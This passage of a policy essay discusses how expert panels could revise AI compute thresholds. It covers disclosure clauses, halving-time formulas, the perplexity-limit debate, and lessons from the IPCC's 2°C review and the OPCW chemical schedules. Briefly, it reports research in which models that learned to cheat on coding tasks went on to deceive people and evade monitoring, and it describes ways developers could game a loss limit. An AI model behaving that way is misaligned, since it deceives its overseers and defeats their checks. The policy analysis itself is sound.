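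Hazardous detail is the strongest reason for not publishing information, and the easiest to accommodate. A biological test, for example, may contain questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon. A panel revising a threshold needs to know what kind of task the model completed, how often, with what tools and after how many attempts, but it does not need the questions and answers themselves.

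Developers might also fear that data they gave a panel would end up with a regulator. The Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after both had volunteered documents. Promising never to pass anything on would encourage candour, but it could force reviewers who discovered a serious breach to choose between breaking the promise and staying silent. A reasonable compromise would be to use the data only to check the threshold, except in cases of imminent danger.

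### The smallest useful clause

A panel that has proposed a number does not need the full record of how every model was made. It needs to know whether any model contradicts the number. The following clause would be about the least that could tell it:

When a panel proposes a threshold, each developer must list every model, released or not, that it trained with more than one-tenth of the proposed computation. It must state whether each model is above or below the proposed amount and give the results of any tests of the relevant capability, including the tools, attempts and computation the testers allowed. Two reviewers, bound to secrecy and with no financial interest in any developer, may read the supporting records on the developer's premises. The developer may remove trade secrets and hazardous detail from what the reviewers publish. The reviewers must state whether the records support the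 proposed threshold, whether redactions affected that conclusion, and whether the developer refused any request.

In the earlier example, a panel proposes 10^26 operations because weak tests failed to reveal that two smaller models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the clause, both models would appear on the list as below 10^26, and the reviewers would see how weak the tests had been. The panel could no longer claim that 10^26 was low enough. It would know which tests to ask for, although it would not learn that the models were dangerous until somebody ran those tests.

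The panel needs to know how much computation was allowed during testing because the UK institute has found that raising this limit changes the measured capability. The one-tenth cutoff for training computation keeps the list of models short, though it would miss a dangerous model trained with less. The panel could ask again with a lower cutoff, but repeated questions would gradually reveal a model's secret training computation. A competitor who learns that a model is below 10^26, above 10^25 and below 3 × 10^25 knows its training computation to within a factor of three. The reviewers should therefore publish a single answer covering all developers where they can, and the panel should have only two or three rounds of questions for each revision.

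The clause depends on developers listing their models honestly. A developer could leave out an internal model, and two reviewers reading the records it gave them might not notice. Staff interviews, whistleblower protection and a signed statement from a senior executive would make this riskier for the company, though none would make it impossible.

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report could impose the clause. A General Assembly resolution does not bind companies, so governments would have to write the duty into their own laws, and the United States would matter most because so many leading developers are there. It would be quicker to use people who already have access. Anthropic and OpenAI could add a sentence to their evaluators' terms allowing evaluators to answer a panel's question about a proposed threshold and publish the answer. The UK institute could also publish answers about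 models it has tested. Published answers would count as existing research, so the UN Panel could cite them without a change to its mandate.

If a developer refused to share capability data, the panel could report the refusal. The panel would also have to give a wider range for its proposed threshold and explain that the missing data were the reason. A refusal would not prove that the company had a dangerous model below that threshold.

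## Working out a revised number and how long it will hold

A panel with enough data can work out a new compute threshold in five steps. It decides the threshold's aim, chooses what to measure, estimates how fast that quantity is changing, adds a margin for error and sets a date for the next review. The aim matters most, because two reasonable aims can produce thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

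### One old threshold, two new ones

The EU settled on its threshold of 10^25 operations in late 2023. Suppose a panel has to update it three years later, at the end of 2026.

Governments might want to keep covering models as capable as those the threshold first covered. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so the threshold has to fall. Let C0 be the original threshold, t the time since governments set it, and h the time in which the computation needed for a given capability halves. The new threshold is then:

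C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

With a halving time of h = 8 months, three years contain 4.5 halvings, which divide the threshold by about 23. A capability that took 10^25 operations at the start would take about 4.4 × 10^23 at the end.

If governments instead want to cover only the few leading models, the threshold has to rise, because the largest training runs use more computation every year. If that computation grows fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise 64-fold in three years, to 6.4 × 10^26.

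The higher threshold is about 1,450 times the lower one, and neither is a mistake. A government needs the lower one if it fears that an ordinary model could help a novice make a weapon, and the higher one if it wants to watch the newest and least understood systems. Scientists can calculate either threshold, but choosing between them is a political decision that has to come first.

People can easily call for a threshold to be both raised and lowered without noticing the conflict. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*. A note at the top says that governments should raise the threshold once models above it turn out to be safe, to keep the focus on the frontier, but the main text says that they must periodically lower it as algorithms and hardware improve. A panel given this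 text as its instructions would not know whether to raise or lower the threshold. Schuett and colleagues found a similar problem among experts, who generally agreed that a threshold needs a justification but reached no consensus on what kind.

### Putting in measured rates

Eight months and fourfold growth are round figures for illustration. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. The value of h is less certain. According to Epoch AI's trends page, as quoted by the online reference site Longterm Wiki, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, which means the computation needed halves in that time.

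| Aim | Assumed rate | 10^25 becomes, after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability | Halves every 12 months | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Same capability | Halves every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Same capability | Halves every 6 months | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Leading few models | Grows 4-fold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Leading few models | Grows 4.6-fold a year | 9.7 × 10^26 |

At Epoch AI's growth rate, the thresholds for the two aims differ by a factor of about 780 to 6,200, depending on h. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about efficiency, so a panel with limited time should spend more of it estimating h than estimating the size of the largest training runs.

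### How many models each threshold would cover

Before proposing a number, a panel should check how many models that number would cover. The table gives median forecasts from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
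| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecasting method estimated 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24 by then. Its forecast of 45 for the end of 2025 was also consistent with the 33 that Epoch AI had identified by the middle of that year. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. For 10^26, Epoch AI separately projected about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending mainly on investment, and 235 by 2030.

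These figures are probably too low. Both sets of forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller models and any that developers have kept secret. Epoch AI also counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 model and R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, count as one.

Even so, the counts indicate how many models a threshold would cover under each aim. Four known models exceeded 10^25 in 2023. A threshold near 10^27 would cover about two models at the end of 2026, so it would again apply only to the leading few. A threshold of 4.4 × 10^23 would probably cover hundreds, because Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025. The European Commission's small evaluation unit could not examine that many closely. A government that chose the lower threshold would need a quick second test to exempt most of the models it covered.

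### The margin and the review date

Whether a margin should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's aim. If the aim is to catch a dangerous capability, missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one, so the panel should lean towards a lower threshold. It could use the shortest plausible h, 6 months, which lowers the figure from 4.4 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^23. If its starting figure was estimated from test scores, it might also divide by 2.2, the average factor by which Epoch AI's estimates of that kind are off, which gives 7 × 10^22.

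Two modest precautions have now made the threshold six times lower. If a panel adds some caution at every step, its threshold will soon cover so many models that it no longer singles any out. The panel would do better to publish its central estimate with a range and let governments decide how cautious to be.

The review date depends on how large an error governments will accept in the threshold. If they accept an error of a factor of d, a threshold meant to hold capability constant lasts for h × log2(d). With h = 8 months, it is off by a factor of two after 8 months and by a factor of four after 16. A threshold for the leading few models lasts a shorter time because, at 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training runs double in size about every five and a half months.

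A panel can also set the threshold for a later date. With yearly reviews and h = 8 months, the correct threshold falls by a factor of 2.8 between one review and the next. A threshold set for the middle of the year starts too strict and ends too lenient, but is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.7.

### What the operation count misses

All of this assumes that computation and capability keep a steady relationship, but three developments have weakened it.

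One is later training, which can add a great deal of capability. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or completing tasks. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index of general capability rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

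A count of training operations leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. A panel that wants to estimate h therefore has to fix the amount of that computation first. Otherwise it may mistake gains from longer running times for gains from more efficient training.

The third is copying from stronger models, usually called distillation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 operations, then trains a small one on the large one's answers with 10^24. The small model gains some of the large model's capability, but counting only its own training gives 10^24. A rule could add the two together, but it would be hard to apply to a company that copied a rival's model through the rival's public service, because the company would not know how much computation the rival had used.

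Each of these lets a model do more than expected from its operation count. A panel that ignores them will set the threshold for dangerous capabilities too high.

### The perplexity exchange

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, and a lower loss is better.

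Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he does not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI did publish the losses of its own models, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards required before each step up.

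The main attraction of basing a threshold on loss is that nobody would have to estimate how fast pretraining is becoming more efficient. A developer that learns to reach the same loss with half the compute can train a better model under a compute threshold, but gains no extra room under a limit on loss. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration.

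But loss measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

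*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese account of the reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's index of general capability, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores higher.

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. This comparison assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's use similar scales, which they seem to, since both give o1 a score of about 142.5.

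A limit on loss could also change what developers do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's concern that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic published research in 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

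Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company might hold back methods it had discovered but could not use, then catch up very quickly once governments relaxed the limit or it decided to break it. A rival could also steal the methods in the meantime. They also warn that developers could game a limit on loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would spot this trick easily, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from ordinary design choices.

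Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because an incomplete limit can still slow development and developers can add to it later. This seems to answer Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning, since Pachocki himself asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity. The argument is less convincing for an agreement to forgo certain systems. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the parties could build the system they had meant to forgo without crossing a limit on loss.

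### Who can compute the figure

A developer can find its model's loss by running the pretrained version on a sample of text. A panel usually cannot, because the calculation requires the pretrained version's probabilities and companies normally offer customers only the finished model. OpenAI's sample came from its own codebase, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement even if they had the model. Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens differently.

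Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. An AI panel could do this, and the evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could run the test. Under a limit on loss, a company would want its model to look worse, unlike in an ordinary exam. The panel would therefore have to keep the test text secret so that companies couldn't train their models to predict it badly.

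Outsiders have a better chance of working out a revised number when the threshold measures what finished models can do. Anyone with access to a released model can run the tests behind a capability index, and an index captures later training as well as pretraining. But tests become less useful as models master them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and which they had nearly mastered fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An index also can't be calculated until a model has been trained, which is too late for an agreement to forgo a system.

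Other proposals measure the company instead of the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computation a company uses to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let a company relabel its capability research as something else. Such a limit would cover reinforcement learning and unused methods, which a limit on loss misses, but it would make a panel depend even more on the company's records.

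For now, a panel should probably keep computation as the first filter, since developers know it before training starts, and use a capability index to check whether the filter still works. Perplexity would be a useful third measure if developers agreed on a common test.

### What a slow report costs

The bodies that might do this work publish at very different intervals. The first part of the IPCC's fifth assessment came out in 2013 and the first part of its sixth in 2021. The OPCW's board gives its broadest advice about every five years, before each review of the treaty. The UN Panel must report to member states every year, and in July 2026 it promised to update its first report progressively with thematic briefs (United Nations). Full editions of the Safety Report came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

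The UN Panel cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, a panel that waits a year will find models completing tasks 3.3 to 8 times as long. After five years, the tasks would be between 380 and 33,000 times as long, which is too wide a range for planning.

The time between reports is only part of the delay. Suppose a panel uses data that are six months old, takes six months to write and agree its report, and proposes a threshold that stays in force for a year. By the end of that year, the threshold rests on two-year-old data. With h = 8 months, it is eight times too high unless the panel set it lower in anticipation. The time states need to decide or to amend a treaty adds to this delay.

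A month saved at any of these stages helps equally, so a panel should save time where it is easiest. Fresher data from developers would help as much as faster drafting. The UN Panel could also publish a short brief on thresholds twice a year, instead of covering them in its annual report, with new estimates of h, the largest training run and the number of models above each threshold. The Safety Report's interim updates could include the same estimates.

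### Reviews, triggers and formulas

With a fixed review date, nobody has to persuade a reluctant government to reopen the question, and companies know when the rules might change. But the rate of technical progress can change between reviews. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a panel had set a limit in January 2026 that was 0.05 below the best model's loss, developers would have needed more than two years to reach it on the old trend but about four months on the new one.

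According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample was small. If the change is real, it could come from more computation, better methods or both. Better methods would mean that h is now shorter than the 6 to 12 month range implies. A panel would need developers' data to find out whether it is.

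Event triggers handle sudden changes better. An agreement could require a review whenever more than 50 known models exceed the threshold, or when an independent tester finds a dangerous capability in a model below it. On the median forecast, the first trigger would have required a review of the 10^25 threshold some time in 2026. A trigger should start a review but not change the number automatically, because a single test may be wrong. Somebody also has to notice the event, and a company that finds a dangerous capability in its own small model may prefer not to report it.

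A formula can move the threshold without anybody proposing a change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines one that links the threshold to the largest existing model. A regulator might look up that model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much computation. In the median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028 (with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35), while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year.

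A threshold that rises with the largest model suits a government that wants to supervise only the few leading companies, provided it knows how large that model is. But one company's huge training run would raise the threshold and release some of its rivals from their duties. The formula would not work as a limit on what states may build, because each larger model would raise the limit for the next.

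To hold capability constant, a formula would have to lower the threshold on a schedule, so an error in h would have lasting effects. If a treaty assumed a halving time of 8 months and the true figure became 4, the threshold would be nearly three times too high after one year. States would also have to exempt models that developers had trained lawfully before each reduction. Yearly reviews with event triggers look safer for this aim, at least until researchers can estimate h more precisely.

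States could also combine a formula with a panel by writing the formula into their agreement and asking the panel to supply only the value of h each year. The UN Panel could probably publish h without prescribing anything, because h is a measurement and states would already have chosen the aim. The threshold would then move without a new proposal.

The political pressure would then shift to the measurement of h. Changing h from 8 months to 10 would nearly double a threshold that had been falling for three years, so a developer with a model just above the threshold would have good reason to dispute the estimate. States could limit how far the threshold may move in one year to reduce the harm from a bad estimate, but this could also keep the threshold too high in a year when progress really had sped up.

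## How the climate panel agrees its text and what it did to the 2°C limit

After a panel works out a revised number, its members still have to agree on the sentence that contains it, and governments have to take that sentence seriously. The IPCC has decades of practice at this. It also helped governments change a threshold, the 2°C limit on global warming, although it recommended neither the old figure nor the new one.

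### From outline to approved summary

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts at a planning meeting draft an outline for each report. The member governments then decide whether to have the report and agree its scope, outline and budget. A government that wants to keep a subject out gets its first chance at this stage, years before anyone argues about wording.

Authors write a first draft based mainly on published research, and other experts normally have eight weeks to review it. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments. When the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see who objected to what and whether the text changed.

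Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through them in detail. They "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the scientists, and each sentence needs consensus. The chapters' lead authors check that the summary stays consistent with them. In practice the scientists can usually keep errors out of the summary, but they can't stop a determined government from blocking an accurate sentence.

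### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

A finding can state both a likelihood and a confidence level. *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) states with high confidence that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. "Likely" means at least a two-in-three chance, and "high confidence" means there was good evidence for that estimate.

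An AI panel could borrow both scales. It might write, with medium confidence, that a threshold would "very likely" have to be below 10^26 operations to catch every model able to help a novice make a weapon. Governments would learn that the panel thinks 10^26 is almost certainly too high, but that it bases this view on rather few tests.

### The end of the guardrail

The pressure to change the 2°C limit came from states. According to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015), heads of government agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 that warming should stay below 2°C and that they would review this limit. Small island states and the least developed countries believed they needed a limit of 1.5°C to survive. Governments made the review formal a year later in Cancún.

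The review ran from 2013 to 2015 under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Its most unusual part was the Structured Expert Dialogue, in which more than 70 experts, many of them from the IPCC, answered governments' questions face to face. Over four sessions, delegates asked about 260 questions. They could question the scientists as hard as they liked, but they did not edit a text.

UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) found that 0.85°C of warming was already doing serious damage. Many had treated 2°C as a "guardrail", a level up to which everyone would be safe, but the report concluded that this idea "no longer works". It proposed treating 2°C as a defence line, an upper limit that governments should defend strictly while preferring less warming. When delegates asked what level would be safe, the experts replied that this required a value judgement.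 The present climate could be unsafe for a village that already faced severe impacts.

There was much less evidence on 1.5°C because few researchers had studied it, so the IPCC's experts improvised. Using the scale on which they had rated each major risk, from very low to very high, they estimated that going from 1.5°C to 2°C would raise a risk by half a step on average. The dialogue's two co-facilitators, who wrote the report, admitted that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust". They still suggested that governments might aim as far below 2°C as possible, as a precaution.

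Governments had asked the co-facilitators for a factual report, but their concluding remarks also argued for restating the goal, which came close to exceeding their mandate. They presented this as their own opinion, writing "we are therefore of the view". Governments therefore received a recommendation that the IPCC itself had not made. An AI panel could do the same by having a separate facilitator listen to the scientists and then give his or her own recommendation.

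Chiew reports in *2013-2015 review* that states disagreed in June 2015 over how to use the document, and that some warned against using its findings selectively. That December they adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The co-facilitators had earlier used the same phrase, "well below 2 °C", which suggests that negotiators had read their text. But more than a hundred countries already supported 1.5°C, so the dialogue probably did more to give reluctant governments a respectable reason to accept that number than to supply it.

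### What half a degree changes

The Paris conference also invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C in 2018. The IPCC accepted in April 2016 and governments approved the summary on 6 October 2018. These are some of its main comparisons:

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% | High; very high for 2°C |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade | High |
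| Insect species that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% | Medium |
| Rise in sea level by 2100 | 0.26–0.77 m | About 0.1 m more | Medium |
| CO2 emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45% lower | About 25% lower | High |
| Net zero CO2 emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 | High |

Together, these give two conditional findings. If the aim is to stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, emissions have to fall by about 45% by 2030. If the aim is 2°C, a 25% cut by then is enough, but almost all coral reefs will be lost. Allen and colleagues also reported that cutting the last tonne of emissions costs roughly three to four times as much for 1.5°C as for 2°C, but they did not say that saving the reefs was worth the extra cost.

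The half-degree difference between 1.5°C and 2°C sounds trivial, and governments could not have known from the limit alone what they were choosing between. They would be in the same position if an AI panel offered them a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 without explaining the consequences of each, including the cost of compliance.

The report also shows how much a number can depend on a technical choice that few politicians would notice. It estimated how much more CO2 the world could emit and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The estimate was 580 billion tonnes using air temperature everywhere, but 770 billion using the more common record, which combines air temperature over land with sea surface temperature. The difference equalled about four and a half years of emissions at the time. The report gave both figures. An AI panel should also publish both figures if, for example,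 its threshold would change depending on whether it counted the computation used to generate training data.

The IPCC took 34 months to go from the invitation to an approved summary, which is quick for the panel. But an AI threshold that had to halve every 8 months to hold capability constant would have fallen by a factor of 19 in that time.

Part of the delay was unavoidable, because much of the research did not exist when the invitation came. Scientists had mostly studied the limit governments already had, and turned to 1.5°C in large numbers only after Paris. The UN Panel, which works from existing research, could face the same problem. If nobody has studied a threshold of 3 × 10^25, governments may have to show interest in that figure before the Panel has anything to assess.

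### Did science set the limit?

*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2015) argues that the 2°C limit was a political compromise between what governments thought achievable and what they thought tolerable, although people often assume scientists discovered it to be the point at which climate change becomes dangerous. The paper states that "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". It finds little evidence of a single sharp threshold for the whole planet, though some local systems do have them.

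National Geographic reports that several international scientific panels suggested 2°C in the early 1990s, partly because it would keep the climate close to the conditions of the previous 12,000 years. Knutti and colleagues are right if an assessment means a full review of the evidence such as the IPCC's, but their sentence can leave the impression that the figure came only from politicians. Scientists also defended the target in their own names after it was agreed, which the IPCC could not do, as in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann, 2016).

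Anyone who recommends 2°C combines evidence about damage with a view about how much damage is acceptable and to whom, so neither episode shows that science can set such a limit. But science did show that 2°C was not safe for everyone. After that, a government could still defend the limit as affordable or realistic, but not as harmless.

AI thresholds can be misunderstood in the same way. No one has found an amount of computation at which models suddenly become dangerous, so a minister who says that science requires a threshold of 10^26 operations is presenting a policy choice as a scientific finding.

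Knutti and colleagues also argue that a limit should use a measure that relates clearly to the aim, that people can observe accurately and know how to control, and that is easy to explain. They think global temperature meets these criteria fairly well. Training computation does well on control and explanation, less well on observation by outsiders, and worst on its relation to the aim. Critics made a similar complaint about temperature. David Victor, a political scientist quoted by National Geographic, said in 2014 that the 2°C figure "isn't very well connected to the damage". Governments kept the limit and then tightened it, so an imperfect measure can stay in use if people can calculate with it.

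### What governments add and take away

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that it makes the findings partly the governments' own, so a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that his own delegation agreed to. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions, describe the process as building joint ownership between governments and scientists.

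*Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) notes that the United States refused to endorse the report's findings even though the meeting had adopted the summary. Approval puts political pressure on a government but does not legally bind it, and in this case that pressure failed to win over one of the largest emitters.

In February 2022 governments spent two weeks approving a 35-page summary, with long arguments over the phrase "losses and damages" (Bomzan 2022, in *IPCC*). Two weeks is short compared with the years of drafting, so approval poses a greater risk to the content than to the schedule. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes the approval of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis, at which delegates from 195 nations argued for a week. Large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi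 Arabia, succeeded in weakening the message.

Governments add text as well as cut it. Mach and colleagues found that summaries generally grow by at least 17% during government review and approval. The additions may include useful explanation, but they may also qualify a clear number so heavily that nobody can act on it.

Abolishing the final meeting would not remove politics from the process. The book chapter *Politics of approval* traces governments' influence back to the election of the IPCC's bureau and the approval of the outline. If a government kept the strictest aim out of an AI panel's outline, it would not need to contest the number later.

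### Cautious scientists

Scientists may also soften their findings without government involvement. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that compared the IPCC's projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Temperature projections were too high in the first report and about right in the next three. Overall, the IPCC's projections were more often too low than too high.

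While preparing the 2007 report, IPCC authors learned that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than their models predicted. They had no reliable way to forecast this, so they left any future acceleration out of their estimate and said so. They published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100. They had considered presenting this range as a probable lower bound, but did not. Soon afterwards, some scientists estimated as much as two metres.

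Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists fear overstating a threat more than understating it. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable attack on scientists for understating a threat. They also suspect that this bias toward understatement is stronger in groups that have to reach consensus than in individuals.

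The pattern is more convincing than the explanation for it. The studies cover only a few quantities and share much of their data. Several of the 2007 authors also told the researchers that leaving out the ice had been the best judgement possible at the time, and they may well be right.

PJ Media's *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026) quotes Roger Pielke Jr., who has long studied the IPCC, on a newer study by Galiani and colleagues that seems to point the other way. The study used three AI systems to score IPCC texts and news coverage over 33 years, and found "a consistent amplification bias" as findings moved from technical chapters to summaries and then to the media. PJ Media is a partisan outlet and plays up the result. The result is still compatible with that of Brysse and colleagues, who compared projections with events, because chapters could understate the danger while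 summaries overstated the chapters. It fits less easily with the idea that governments mostly weaken summaries, although the scoring might count the loss of technical detail as alarm.

For AI, the cautious bias is the more worrying of the two. Missing capability data already tend to make a threshold for dangerous capabilities too high, and members afraid of looking alarmist would push it higher still. If a panel leaves out how much later training adds to a model's abilities because it cannot estimate the amount, it should present its result as a ceiling ("no higher than 10^25") rather than a best estimate. The IPCC could have done the equivalent with sea level.

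### Choosing a method for a contested number

The two AI bodies publish their reports without government approval. The UN Panel's July 2026 report represents a "broad consensus" of its members, and the United Nations says members do not have to endorse every point. The Safety Report's chair has final responsibility for its text, and governments' nominees can only comment on it.

Both methods are faster than the IPCC's and give governments no chance to delete a finding, but their weaknesses would show if they were used to set a number. Forty people can broadly agree with a report while fifteen of them think its threshold is too high, and readers wouldn't know about the disagreement. A number from the Safety Report would be clearer, but opponents could dismiss it as Bengio's own.

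Line-by-line approval looks like the worst choice for a threshold that states will contest. They will have to vote on the threshold itself anyway. If they can also veto the finding behind it, a government with commercial or military objections can present them as scientific doubts and never have to defend them in public. Compromise wording may do little harm in a sentence about coral reefs, but a developer could not follow a threshold worded vaguely enough to satisfy both the states that want 10^25 and those that want 10^26.

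A better arrangement would give governments most of their influence at the beginning. They would agree the question and the aims, as they agree an IPCC outline, and any government could add an aim so that nobody could exclude the strictest one. The scientists would then work out a figure for each aim. Governments would comment in writing, and the panel would publish the comments with its replies. Governments would also question the scientists in a session modelled on the Structured Expert Dialogue. At the end, governments would accept or decline the report as a whole, as they do with the IPCC's chapters.

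States will feel less bound by a number they did not approve. This loss matters most for an agreement to forgo certain systems, because each party has to trust that nobody has rigged the limit. But American delegates took part in approving the 1.5°C summary, and their government still refused to endorse the findings. Governments may gain as much trust from spending a week questioning the scientists as from spending it editing their text.

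The IPCC also has a quicker format, the technical paper, that would suit regular updates. It can write one at the request of the climate convention's member states, using only material from its earlier reports. Experts and governments review the draft together for at least four weeks, governments then get at least four more for a final review, and nobody has to approve the text. An AI panel could settle its method in a full report and then publish new figures in technical papers. With a halving time of 8 months, eight weeks of review would make the threshold wrong by less than 20%.

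### Recording dissent

IPCC authors must describe competing views with significant scientific support, together with the arguments for them. The IPCC (2024) also requires its review editors to ensure that an annex describes significant differences that remain. In a technical paper, a footnote can describe these differences. The UN Panel allows a statement of differences at the end of its report.

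These rules work for disagreements about interpretation. Disagreements about a number can be reported more exactly, because every member can give a figure. Before the discussion starts, each member of an AI panel could privately write down a threshold for each aim and the halving time it is based on. The panel would then publish the spread of answers next to the agreed figure. It might report, for example, that 29 of 40 members chose between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, eight chose less and three chose more. Collecting answers before the discussion would also limit the pull that Brysse and colleagues suspect groups exert towards the least dramatic answer.

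The spread should be anonymous, since some members work for companies or state institutions that would dislike their answers. Members who disagreed could also sign a short dissent, provided they gave a different number, named the assumption behind the difference and said what evidence would change their minds. If most dissents were about the halving time, governments would know which measurement to fund next.

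## How scientific advice has changed the chemical weapons lists

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advises on the schedules, the lists that determine which chemicals states have to declare and open to inspection. These lists are closer to a set of AI thresholds than the single number that climate scientists helped governments to change. States can change the schedules by a fixed procedure with deadlines. They first did so in 2019, after an attack with a nerve agent that was on none of the lists.

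### The three schedules and the wider ban

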